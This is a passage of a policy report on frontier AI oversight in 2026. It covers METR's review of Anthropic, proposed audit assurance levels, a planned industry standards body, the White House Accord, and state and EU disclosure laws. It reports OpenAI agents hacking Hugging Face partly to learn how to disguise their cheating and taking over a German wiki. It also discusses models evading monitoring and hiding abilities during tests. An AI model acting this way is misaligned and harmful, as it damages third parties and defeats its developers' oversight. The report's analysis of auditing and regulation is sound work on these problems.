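METR saw only summaries of the conversations with the five employees, though it had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on them. It recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an answer option such as "less than 1%".

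METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It agreed because its own tests suggested that the model couldn't automate research in key fields, and because months of public use had produced no credible report of the model doing so. This evidence emerged after Anthropic released the model, so the review couldn't have shown in February whether the release was safe.

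METR began the review on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and finished on 27 April. It wrote one version of the review about the report as it stood and another that accounted for the corrections it expected. It dropped the complaint about the miscounted answer from the second version.

Anthropic had the right to redact sensitive information and to veto publication. It redacted nothing, and it let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, which would have made a veto embarrassing. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no veto. That seems right, because reviewers may soften a report to avoid a veto, even if the company never uses it.

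### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want a more demanding practice, which they call frontier AI auditing. Outsiders with extensive but secure access to confidential information would rigorously check whether a developer's safety and security claims are true, and whether its systems and conduct meet the relevant standards. A company's internal auditors wouldn't count as independent. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that do this kind of assessment, including METR, Apollo Research and SaferAI, so they have a stake in the idea.

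An audit should cover the whole company, because a correct finding about one system can be misleading about the others. A company may have a well-protected public model and a riskier internal one with access to more tools, as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face showed. The company may also change a filter or connect a new tool soon after the audit ends.

The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. The cost figures are the paper's own estimates and are very uncertain.

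| Level | Length and cost | What auditors see | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one system, some internal documents and a few staff | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months; $1 million or more | Deeper access to key models, samples of logs, decision records, and staff from several teams | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud |
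| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model and all relevant records, with continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Completely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1, the auditor largely takes the company's word and looks for glaring problems. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits at this level.

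At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they collect themselves. They rerun some of the company's tests, check that the model they examined is the one customers use, and compare written policies with what staff do. This can reveal that a company was careless or reported only its best results, but the auditors still assume that the company isn't actively trying to deceive them.

AAL-3 gives auditors the authority to examine anything and to review major decisions as the company makes them. It also requires someone other than the company to pay for the audit. The evaluators that Anthropic's chief executive wants to embed in AI companies would have some of this access.

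At AAL-4, auditors assume that a well-funded company may be cheating. Several teams work independently, test samples of hardware for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers who reveal hidden computing power. The paper suggests that countries may need this level to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

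### One safety claim at two levels

Suppose a developer claims that its agents never have internet access during cyberattack tests. It runs 1,000 of these tests a year, some through an outside partner, and in five of the tests someone has left a connection open. Anthropic found mistakes like this in 2026.

At AAL-1, an auditor might read the network plans, interview the person in charge and examine 20 test setups. Even if the auditor picks the 20 at random, there is about a 90% chance of missing all five faulty ones. If the company picks them, the chance could be higher. The auditor can honestly report finding no open connections in 20 setups, but a reader could easily mistake this for proof that the claim is true. Examining 200 setups would still leave a 33% chance of missing all five.

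At AAL-3, the auditor would receive network records from every test, including the partner's. The auditor would also compare the list of tests with the computing power the company had used, since an unlisted test would leave some of it unexplained. This should catch all five faults, perhaps on the day they happened. It would fail if someone had tampered with the records, which AAL-4 is meant to address.

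Neither audit would establish whether the agents would try to escape if they noticed an open connection. Finding out would require a way to measure a model's intentions, or at least to predict its behaviour in untested situations.

### Is auditing premature?

Cotra thinks that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse" because there is no method for auditing the risk of losing control of AI. A company can report good scores on alignment tests, but its training may only have taught the model to do well on those tests. Nobody can confidently put an upper limit on the risk, even for the next few months, because AI that improves itself might suddenly become much more capable. Outsiders would therefore have no good way to check an auditor's claim that the risk was low.

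Cotra would rather have outside investigators work like scientists, forming hypotheses about the danger, looking for evidence in many ways and publishing as much of it as possible. Readers would have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but they could judge the evidence for themselves. Rival companies could copy safety methods that worked. Scientists outside the companies, who stand to gain much less from faster AI than employees do, could join the debate. Evaluators who were too friendly to the company would also be easier to spot. Cotra's own investigation of the Hugging Face attack fell a little short of this ideal because it described its methods but didn't include the prompts or code.

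Brundage and colleagues argue for audits because transparency alone isn't enough, since many important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They would give the full audit report to the company's board, and sometimes to regulators, and give the public a summary or a redacted version.

Cotra disagrees with Brundage and colleagues mostly about whether the public should get an expert's conclusion or the evidence behind it. Both want outsiders to see much more than they usually do now and to document their work well enough for others to check it. Cotra accepts that verification is a valuable job for outsiders, and Brundage and colleagues admit that nobody has yet agreed on detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI.

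Cotra's objection is strong against certifying that a model won't escape human control. It is much weaker against auditing the company's conduct, because checking whether a company monitored its tests or followed its release procedure requires no new science. In its review of Anthropic, for example, METR could spot the miscounted answer from what Anthropic told it about the survey, but checking could not turn the opinions of 16 employees into a measurement of risk. Companies could therefore start auditing conduct now, while investigators publish evidence about the models and hold off on certifying that the risk is low.

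### What other industries learned

Many industries accepted outside checks only after a disaster. In the United States, drug companies could sell new medicines without approval until one containing sulfanilamide had killed more than 100 people in 1937.

Financial auditing is perhaps the closest comparison, because auditors read highly confidential records and publish a conclusion that investors can use. Its failures also provide the clearest warnings. Enron and Wirecard both had outside auditors, and Brundage and colleagues link such failures to auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. After Enron, the United States created a board to set standards for auditors and inspect their work, and they recommend a similar body for AI. Investors also tend to think a clean audit rules out fraud, although auditors promise much less. Stating the assurance level on every AI audit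 should reduce this misunderstanding.

Auditors may find it harder to stay independent in AI than in finance because there are so few frontier developers. Financial rules often treat a client as a possible threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. A firm that audited only six AI companies and charged each the same would get about 17% of its revenue from each. To reduce this dependence, it could take on other kinds of client, or an industry-wide fund could pay it. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 on alternative ways of paying auditors.

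Other industries offer narrower lessons. The Boeing 737 MAX disasters showed the danger of letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work. The example of Underwriters Laboratories, which tests consumer products, shows that companies will voluntarily pay for certification if buyers avoid uncertified products. AI developers face less of this pressure because buyers mostly don't penalise secrecy. Security companies that hire people to break into their own systems have learned that creative attacks find faults a checklist would miss.

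These comparisons work less well for standards, because a financial auditor can check a company's accounts against detailed accounting rules, while an AI auditor often has little to check against except the company's own promises.

### The planned standards body

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Google and Anthropic to create an organisation that would write common standards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the organisation would have no government oversight and might start by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

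The companies first wanted a body with federal oversight, but a draft executive order to create one didn't win enough support inside the Trump administration. They modelled their own version on FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms on the industry's behalf (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Unlike the new body, FINRA answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Reports on the new body don't describe what it could do to a member that broke its rules.

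*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese-language account of a story in The Information, gives the fullest description of what the AI safety organization planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would do. It would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, work out how companies should carry out their voluntary promises, and certify auditors. Its founders hadn't decided whether it should also test models itself. Some thought CAISI lacked the resources to do all the testing that frontier models need, but how the two would divide the work was unsettled.

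Membership was also undecided. The founders didn't expect to include Meta or most developers of open models in the first round of assessments, though that could change if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry worried that the standards could become a barrier to competitors, especially developers of open models.

Certifying auditors could be the body's most useful job, but it would also let the companies help decide who is qualified to inspect them. The possible scientific advisers reportedly include Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though the organisers hadn't yet approached everyone on their list. Both know the subject very well, but if METR applied for certification while its founder advised the certifier, someone else would have to decide.

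### The White House Accord

Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, AI companies may sign contracts with auditors before the new body has any standards. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the accord on 29 September 2026. It contained four commitments but no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force in early December.

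| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Give a team of its own staff the job of watching over model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce which technical safety controls it plans to introduce, and when |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check its compliance |

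The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The dates are also awkward, because each company is supposed to hire an auditor a month before it needs minimum standards for the auditor to check. That could work if the auditor helped identify gaps in the standards, but an auditor that helped write them would later be judging its own work.

The published deadlines leave the most important questions about the audits open:

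- On independence, they require the auditor to be external but set no limit on fees from one client, other business with the company, or staff who recently worked there. Each company also hires its own auditor.
- On scope, they don't specify whether the auditor will test models, review the company's evidence or check its conduct, or whether the work covers models that only staff can use.
- On publication, they don't require a company to publish the audit report or even a summary.

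A company could therefore meet the December deadline with anything from a short paperwork review to several years of close inspection. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Desai has a commercial interest, since Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, but the question is a good one. The standards body might eventually answer it for the companies that join, though three of the six signatories aren't among its founders.

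Other audit firms are interested too. The accounting firm EY's guide for company boards, *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026), encourages directors to oversee AI more actively. Large accounting firms know how to examine controls and manage conflicts of interest, but they would probably need specialists to judge whether a model had hidden an ability during a test. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could hire such specialists as subcontractors and take responsibility for the whole audit.

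The administration could still make some of this compulsory. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to turn the Accord into binding rules, although at the signing the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Binding rules would have to define an acceptable auditor and an adequate audit, which the companies can for now decide for themselves.

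## Disclosure laws and their enforcement

California's main AI safety law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires each large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, but it lets the companies write most of the rules themselves and doesn't specify how safe a model has to be. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, which take effect on 1 January 2027.

### What SB 53 requires

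The California Legislature defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 calculations. The total includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. At 400 trillion useful calculations a second per chip, 30,000 chips would take about 96 days to reach that threshold. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

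Most of the duties fall on large developers. Their frameworks must describe how they approach ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, the security of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. They must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of a material change, publish the new version with a justification. xAI and Google DeepMind gave no clear reasons when they rewrote their frameworks in 2025. They would probably have to give some now, but no official has to decide whether the reasons are good.

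A large developer must also publish a report on each new frontier model no later than the model's release. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as this report. Google's three-week delay in publishing a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro would therefore be hard to defend today, unless Google could show that it had made the model available mainly for outsiders to evaluate.

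Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about a model, such as its intended uses and any restrictions, report critical safety incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. However, this part of SB 53 allows fines only against large developers for breaking these rules.

Some information goes to California's Office of Emergency Services but not to the public. All frontier developers send the office their incident reports. Large developers also send it summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The reports and summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the office will send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised information about incidents. There are so few frontier developers that a report detailed enough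 to be useful might identify them. SB 53 doesn't require even an anonymised summary of the internal-use assessments, although the incidents of 2026 mostly involved models that companies were still developing or testing.

### Rules the company writes itself

According to a legislative analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and it "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what they disclose. A large developer that then fails to comply with its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

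The law is strictest with developers that make precise promises and don't revise them in time. Suppose one developer promises that fewer than 1% of jailbreaks will succeed, and its tests find that 2% do. Another promises "appropriate" safeguards, and 20% of jailbreaks succeed. The state could fine the first developer, but the second would have a decent defence even though jailbreaks succeed ten times as often on its model. The first developer could also raise its limit to 5% before the next release, as long as it published a justification.

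Still, a company that weakens a promise now has to do so publicly, which gives customers, journalists and legislators a chance to object. If it breaks a promise it hasn't changed, it can face serious consequences, as OpenAI may.

OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53. The framework requires it to assess each new model for four dangers (cyber offense, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and assign the model a tier for each. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reports that OpenAI published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI broke the law at least three times by omitting them. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said of companies that "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," but that they then have to follow them.

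OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to serious risks. But according to the Midas Project, that framework includes no assessment of loss of control.

The complaint has two possible grounds under the statute. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it didn't follow its own framework. If it assigned them but kept them private, it may have left out results it had to summarise when it released the models. OpenAI could argue that the law requires summaries, not every score, and that its system cards summarise equivalent tests. This defence is reasonable for cyberattacks, since OpenAI publicly rated Astra as Critical, but much weaker for loss of control, because the system cards have no section on it. The complaint is also simpler than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, which depended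 on how to read an ambiguous clause.

### Did the Hugging Face attack have to be reported?

Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and the table compares them with the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

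| Critical safety incident | Does the attack fit? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, causes death or injury | No, there were no known injuries |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No, nothing suggests 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or injury | No, OpenAI lost control, but there were no known injuries |
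| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to elicit such deception don't count | Arguable |

Pho reported that state officials said the attack fell below the reporting threshold. The first three definitions support their position, but it is less clear whether the fourth does. The agents attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to disguise their cheating, which could count as deceiving their developer to get around its controls. The exception for tests may not apply, because OpenAI was testing whether its agents could hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI.

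The argument would then be about whether the attack showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Hundreds of agents working together to break into another company seems like fairly good evidence that it did. OpenAI could reply that it already knew the models were skilled hackers, or that such an attack was still far from causing $1 billion in damage. The developer makes this judgement first, and has an obvious reason to decide that it doesn't need to report anything.

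The definition involving model weights leaves a larger gap. If a foreign government stole the weights of the world's most capable model, this definition wouldn't require the developer to report the theft until someone died or was hurt. SB 53's whistleblower protections use a broader definition that also includes property damage. A theft that led only to property damage could therefore count as a critical safety incident under the whistleblower protections without the company having to report it as one.

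A report to the state might not have changed much in July, because Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. A wider rule could have made more difference when OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki. OpenAI officials reportedly knew about the takeover for weeks before Reuters revealed it. If developers had been required to report every loss of control within 15 days, the state would probably have found out before Reuters published the story. The public might still have had to wait for Reuters, because the reports are confidential.

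### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois's is the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes all three state laws as following one template, with closely matching definitions and thresholds. The table's enforcement details for New York come from EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), and those for Illinois come from the law firm Latham & Watkins and a statement by Illinois Senate Democrats.

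| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models above 10^26 calculations, with most duties for developers above $500 million in revenue | Very similar to California | Very similar to California | General-purpose models, with the strictest duties normally starting at 10^25 calculations |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a framework, and summarise risk assessments at release | Similar, plus registration and fees that fund oversight | Similar, plus a yearly independent audit | Assess and reduce serious risks. The Code adds a framework and a report to the EU on each model |
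| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 in urgent cases | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

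The EU's law is the strictest of the four because it requires developers of the riskiest models to reduce serious risks whether or not they have promised to. The European Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself and, ultimately, order a company to withdraw it from the market. The Code of Practice is voluntary, but following it is the easiest way for a company to show that it complies with the Act. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, so it has to show compliance another way. The Code also lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable, so the EU still has part of California's problem.

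The Code would probably treat an attack like the one on Hugging Face differently, because it gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, even if nobody gets hurt. OpenAI might still argue that the Act doesn't cover a research prototype it never intended to release in Europe.

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits. Latham & Watkins describes them as compliance audits, so a developer with vague promises could pass one easily. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the bill also sets rules for auditors' access and for publishing the results, both of which the White House Accord leaves open.

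New York's main contribution may be a regulator funded by fees from large developers. These developers must register with the office, which is part of the state's Department of Financial Services and opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. A week later, the state's attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, though the unit was still hiring. Staff who understand the technology could matter more than whether the maximum fine is $1 million or $3 million.

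Once the laws in New York and Illinois take effect, three states will be collecting confidential reports, often from the same companies. A state that sees only some of the reports could easily miss a pattern. Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states exchange the reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

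### How much a $1 million fine matters

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue breaks its own framework once. The maximum fine in California would be $1 million, which is 0.005% of its yearly revenue, or about 26 minutes of revenue. The EU's maximum of 3% would be $600 million, or about 11 days of revenue.

A fixed fine also takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. For a developer with revenue of just over $500 million, $1 million is about 0.2%, 40 times the share that the larger company would pay.

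California can fine a company for each violation, but SB 53 doesn't define what counts as one. If a company failed to publish four risk tiers for each of three models, a court might count three violations or twelve. For the developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, twelve maximum fines would still equal only about five hours of revenue.

A ruling that a company had broken its safety framework could hurt it more than the fine. Investors might ask whether its other statements were true, and people suing the company could use the ruling as evidence. But only the attorney general can sue for these fines. If the attorney general does nothing, a watchdog group like the Midas Project can complain publicly but can't sue the company under this part of the law.

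### Enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, California seems to have fined no one under SB 53. The California Department of Justice said in September that it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with state laws more broadly, but it doesn't appear to have announced a decision on either of the Midas Project's complaints.

California's November lawsuit against OpenAI relies mainly on laws older than SB 53. The front page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance but not SB 53. The unfair competition law covers business practices that violate other laws, so an SB 53 violation could still support the state's case.

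These older laws have the advantage for the state that they don't require 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The state can also ask a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, whereas SB 53 provides only fines for breaking a framework. In its complaint, the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. In effect, the state wants the court to hold OpenAI to a standard of reasonable care, which the legislature left out of SB 53. It is far from certain that a court will agree that testing an AI model can be a public nuisance.

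Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations. If true, this is a bad sign for a law that depends heavily on companies' willingness to describe their own problems.

California's first yearly report on incidents isn't due until 2027, so the public doesn't know how many critical incidents, if any, developers have reported to the state. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026 and doesn't appear to have done so yet.

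A year without fines isn't much evidence that SB 53 has failed, since investigations take time and some companies may have obeyed it. The law has also given outsiders more to use when they challenge companies, as the Midas Project did in its complaint about the missing tiers. But California hasn't yet shown that it will punish a company that breaks its own rules.

### California's next steps

*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes two recently signed laws that should make outside checks easier to arrange. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The governor's advisers later recommended making independent oversight mandatory, which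 suggests that neither law requires developers to hire an auditor.

An executive order in September 2026 told state agencies to speed up their work on both laws. Governor Gavin Newsom also asked a group of experts how to update California's AI safety rules. On 18 November, the state published their recommendations, which go much further than SB 53:

- The state would set minimum standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and release.
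- Companies would report more kinds of incident and have a verified way to shut down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could limit the development and use of AI that designs its own successors.

The first recommendation largely abandons the idea that each company should choose its own rules. It also moves California back towards SB 1047, a bill Newsom vetoed in 2024 that included minimum standards and a "kill switch" for models. Newsom says the veto was right at the time. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, called the governor's change of position "a 'Welcome to the team' situation", according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026).

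The recommendations still need legislation. In early December, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would lower SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. This change alone wouldn't have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which caused no known injuries. The bill's requirement that companies disclose loss-of-control incidents like those of 2026 would probably have made more difference. Bauer-Kahan's office considers it unclear whether SB 53 required companies to report any of those incidents.

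AB 1 would also let a state agency shut down models in an emergency. The legislature can't take up the bill until January, and Newsom is in his final weeks in office, so his successor will probably decide whether it becomes law.

OpenAI wants stricter rules too, although it lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company asked the state to require stronger cybersecurity and monitoring of models during training and testing. OpenAI had already paid for such safeguards, and one expert warned that smaller competitors might struggle to afford them. The concern is fair, but the proposal also addresses the failure that led to the Hugging Face attack. Legislators could reduce the cost to competitors by requiring monitoring only for models with dangerous capabilities.

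### Federal access before release

The US government has more influence than California over when companies release their models, but the public knows much less about how the federal government uses that influence. In June 2026, an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order rejected any licensing requirement.

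The arrangement soon looked less voluntary. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that the result is, in practice, a licensing system.

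In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Some secrecy makes sense, because detailed test results could help someone carry out a cyberattack. But this doesn't justify hiding the criteria for holding back a model, how long a review can last, or how a company can challenge a decision. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the government stopped a model because it was dangerous or because its developer had fallen out of favour.

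One clear advantage of the arrangement over SB 53 is that officials can examine a model before its public release and act on what they find without waiting for a company to break a promise. Access before release wouldn't necessarily have prevented the Hugging Face attack, though, because the model mainly responsible was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

### The case for "trust but verify"

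*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the thinking behind SB 53. It argues that AI changes so quickly that governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. It presents SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for better rules. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so they design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) set out this approach before the law passed.

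The report discloses that, after working on it, some contributors joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives incident reports. It recommends that California go beyond SB 53 by strengthening independent evaluation, making sure the government hears about serious incidents, and preparing for AI that fully automates its own development.

The events of 2026 partly support the argument. Within a year of SB 53 taking effect, legislators had seen that its incident definitions were too narrow and had started to rewrite them. A detailed safety standard written in 2025 might have missed the same danger and been harder to change. However, California learned about the gap from Hugging Face, journalists and OpenAI's voluntary statements, and there is no public sign that any report under SB 53 revealed it.

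So far the law has relied much more on trusting companies' reports than on checking them. The Office of Emergency Services can review what companies send it, and the attorney general can sue them, but SB 53 doesn't give either the power to test a model or inspect a company's systems. It requires companies to provide summaries of their risk assessments, but not the data behind them. The auditors under SB 813 and AB 1405 could help check companies' reports, but only if companies are required to give them access.

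### Too weak or too burdensome?

Some critics think disclosure isn't enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that transparency and verification may be too slow to protect people from an unexpected danger. If the government learns that a catastrophe is about to happen, it needs the legal power to act, which SB 53 doesn't provide. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, writes that the bill lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, which supports AB 1, said the law had made Californians perhaps "somewhat safer, but certainly not safe".

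These critics are right that in an emergency, a company's promise to publish a report is no substitute for someone with the authority to shut down a dangerous system. Their case for a full safety standard is harder to act on, because nobody knows how to prove that a very capable model will stay under control. But California could set some minimum rules without solving that problem, by requiring companies to monitor every test in which a model might attack real computers and to report stolen weights before anyone gets hurt.

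The opposite complaint is that state laws burden developers. From January 2027, a company that loses control of a model may have to decide within 72 hours whether the incident meets New York's and Illinois's definitions, then check it against California's and perhaps the EU's, all while its engineers are trying to contain the problem. A single federal reporting rule could be simpler, and SB 53 allows California to accept a federal report in place of a state one if the federal requirements are at least as strict.

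The cost argument is less convincing against the current laws, since their heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The cheapest kind of audit that Brundage and colleagues describe costs $300,000–600,000, or about 0.06–0.12% of revenue for the smallest of these developers. The three states have also kept their laws similar, so a company can reuse much of its compliance work across them.

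The complaint would be much stronger if California adopted its November recommendations without a similar threshold. "All AI companies" would then include businesses with little in common, such as a start-up that adapts someone else's model to sort invoices and a company training the most capable model in the world.
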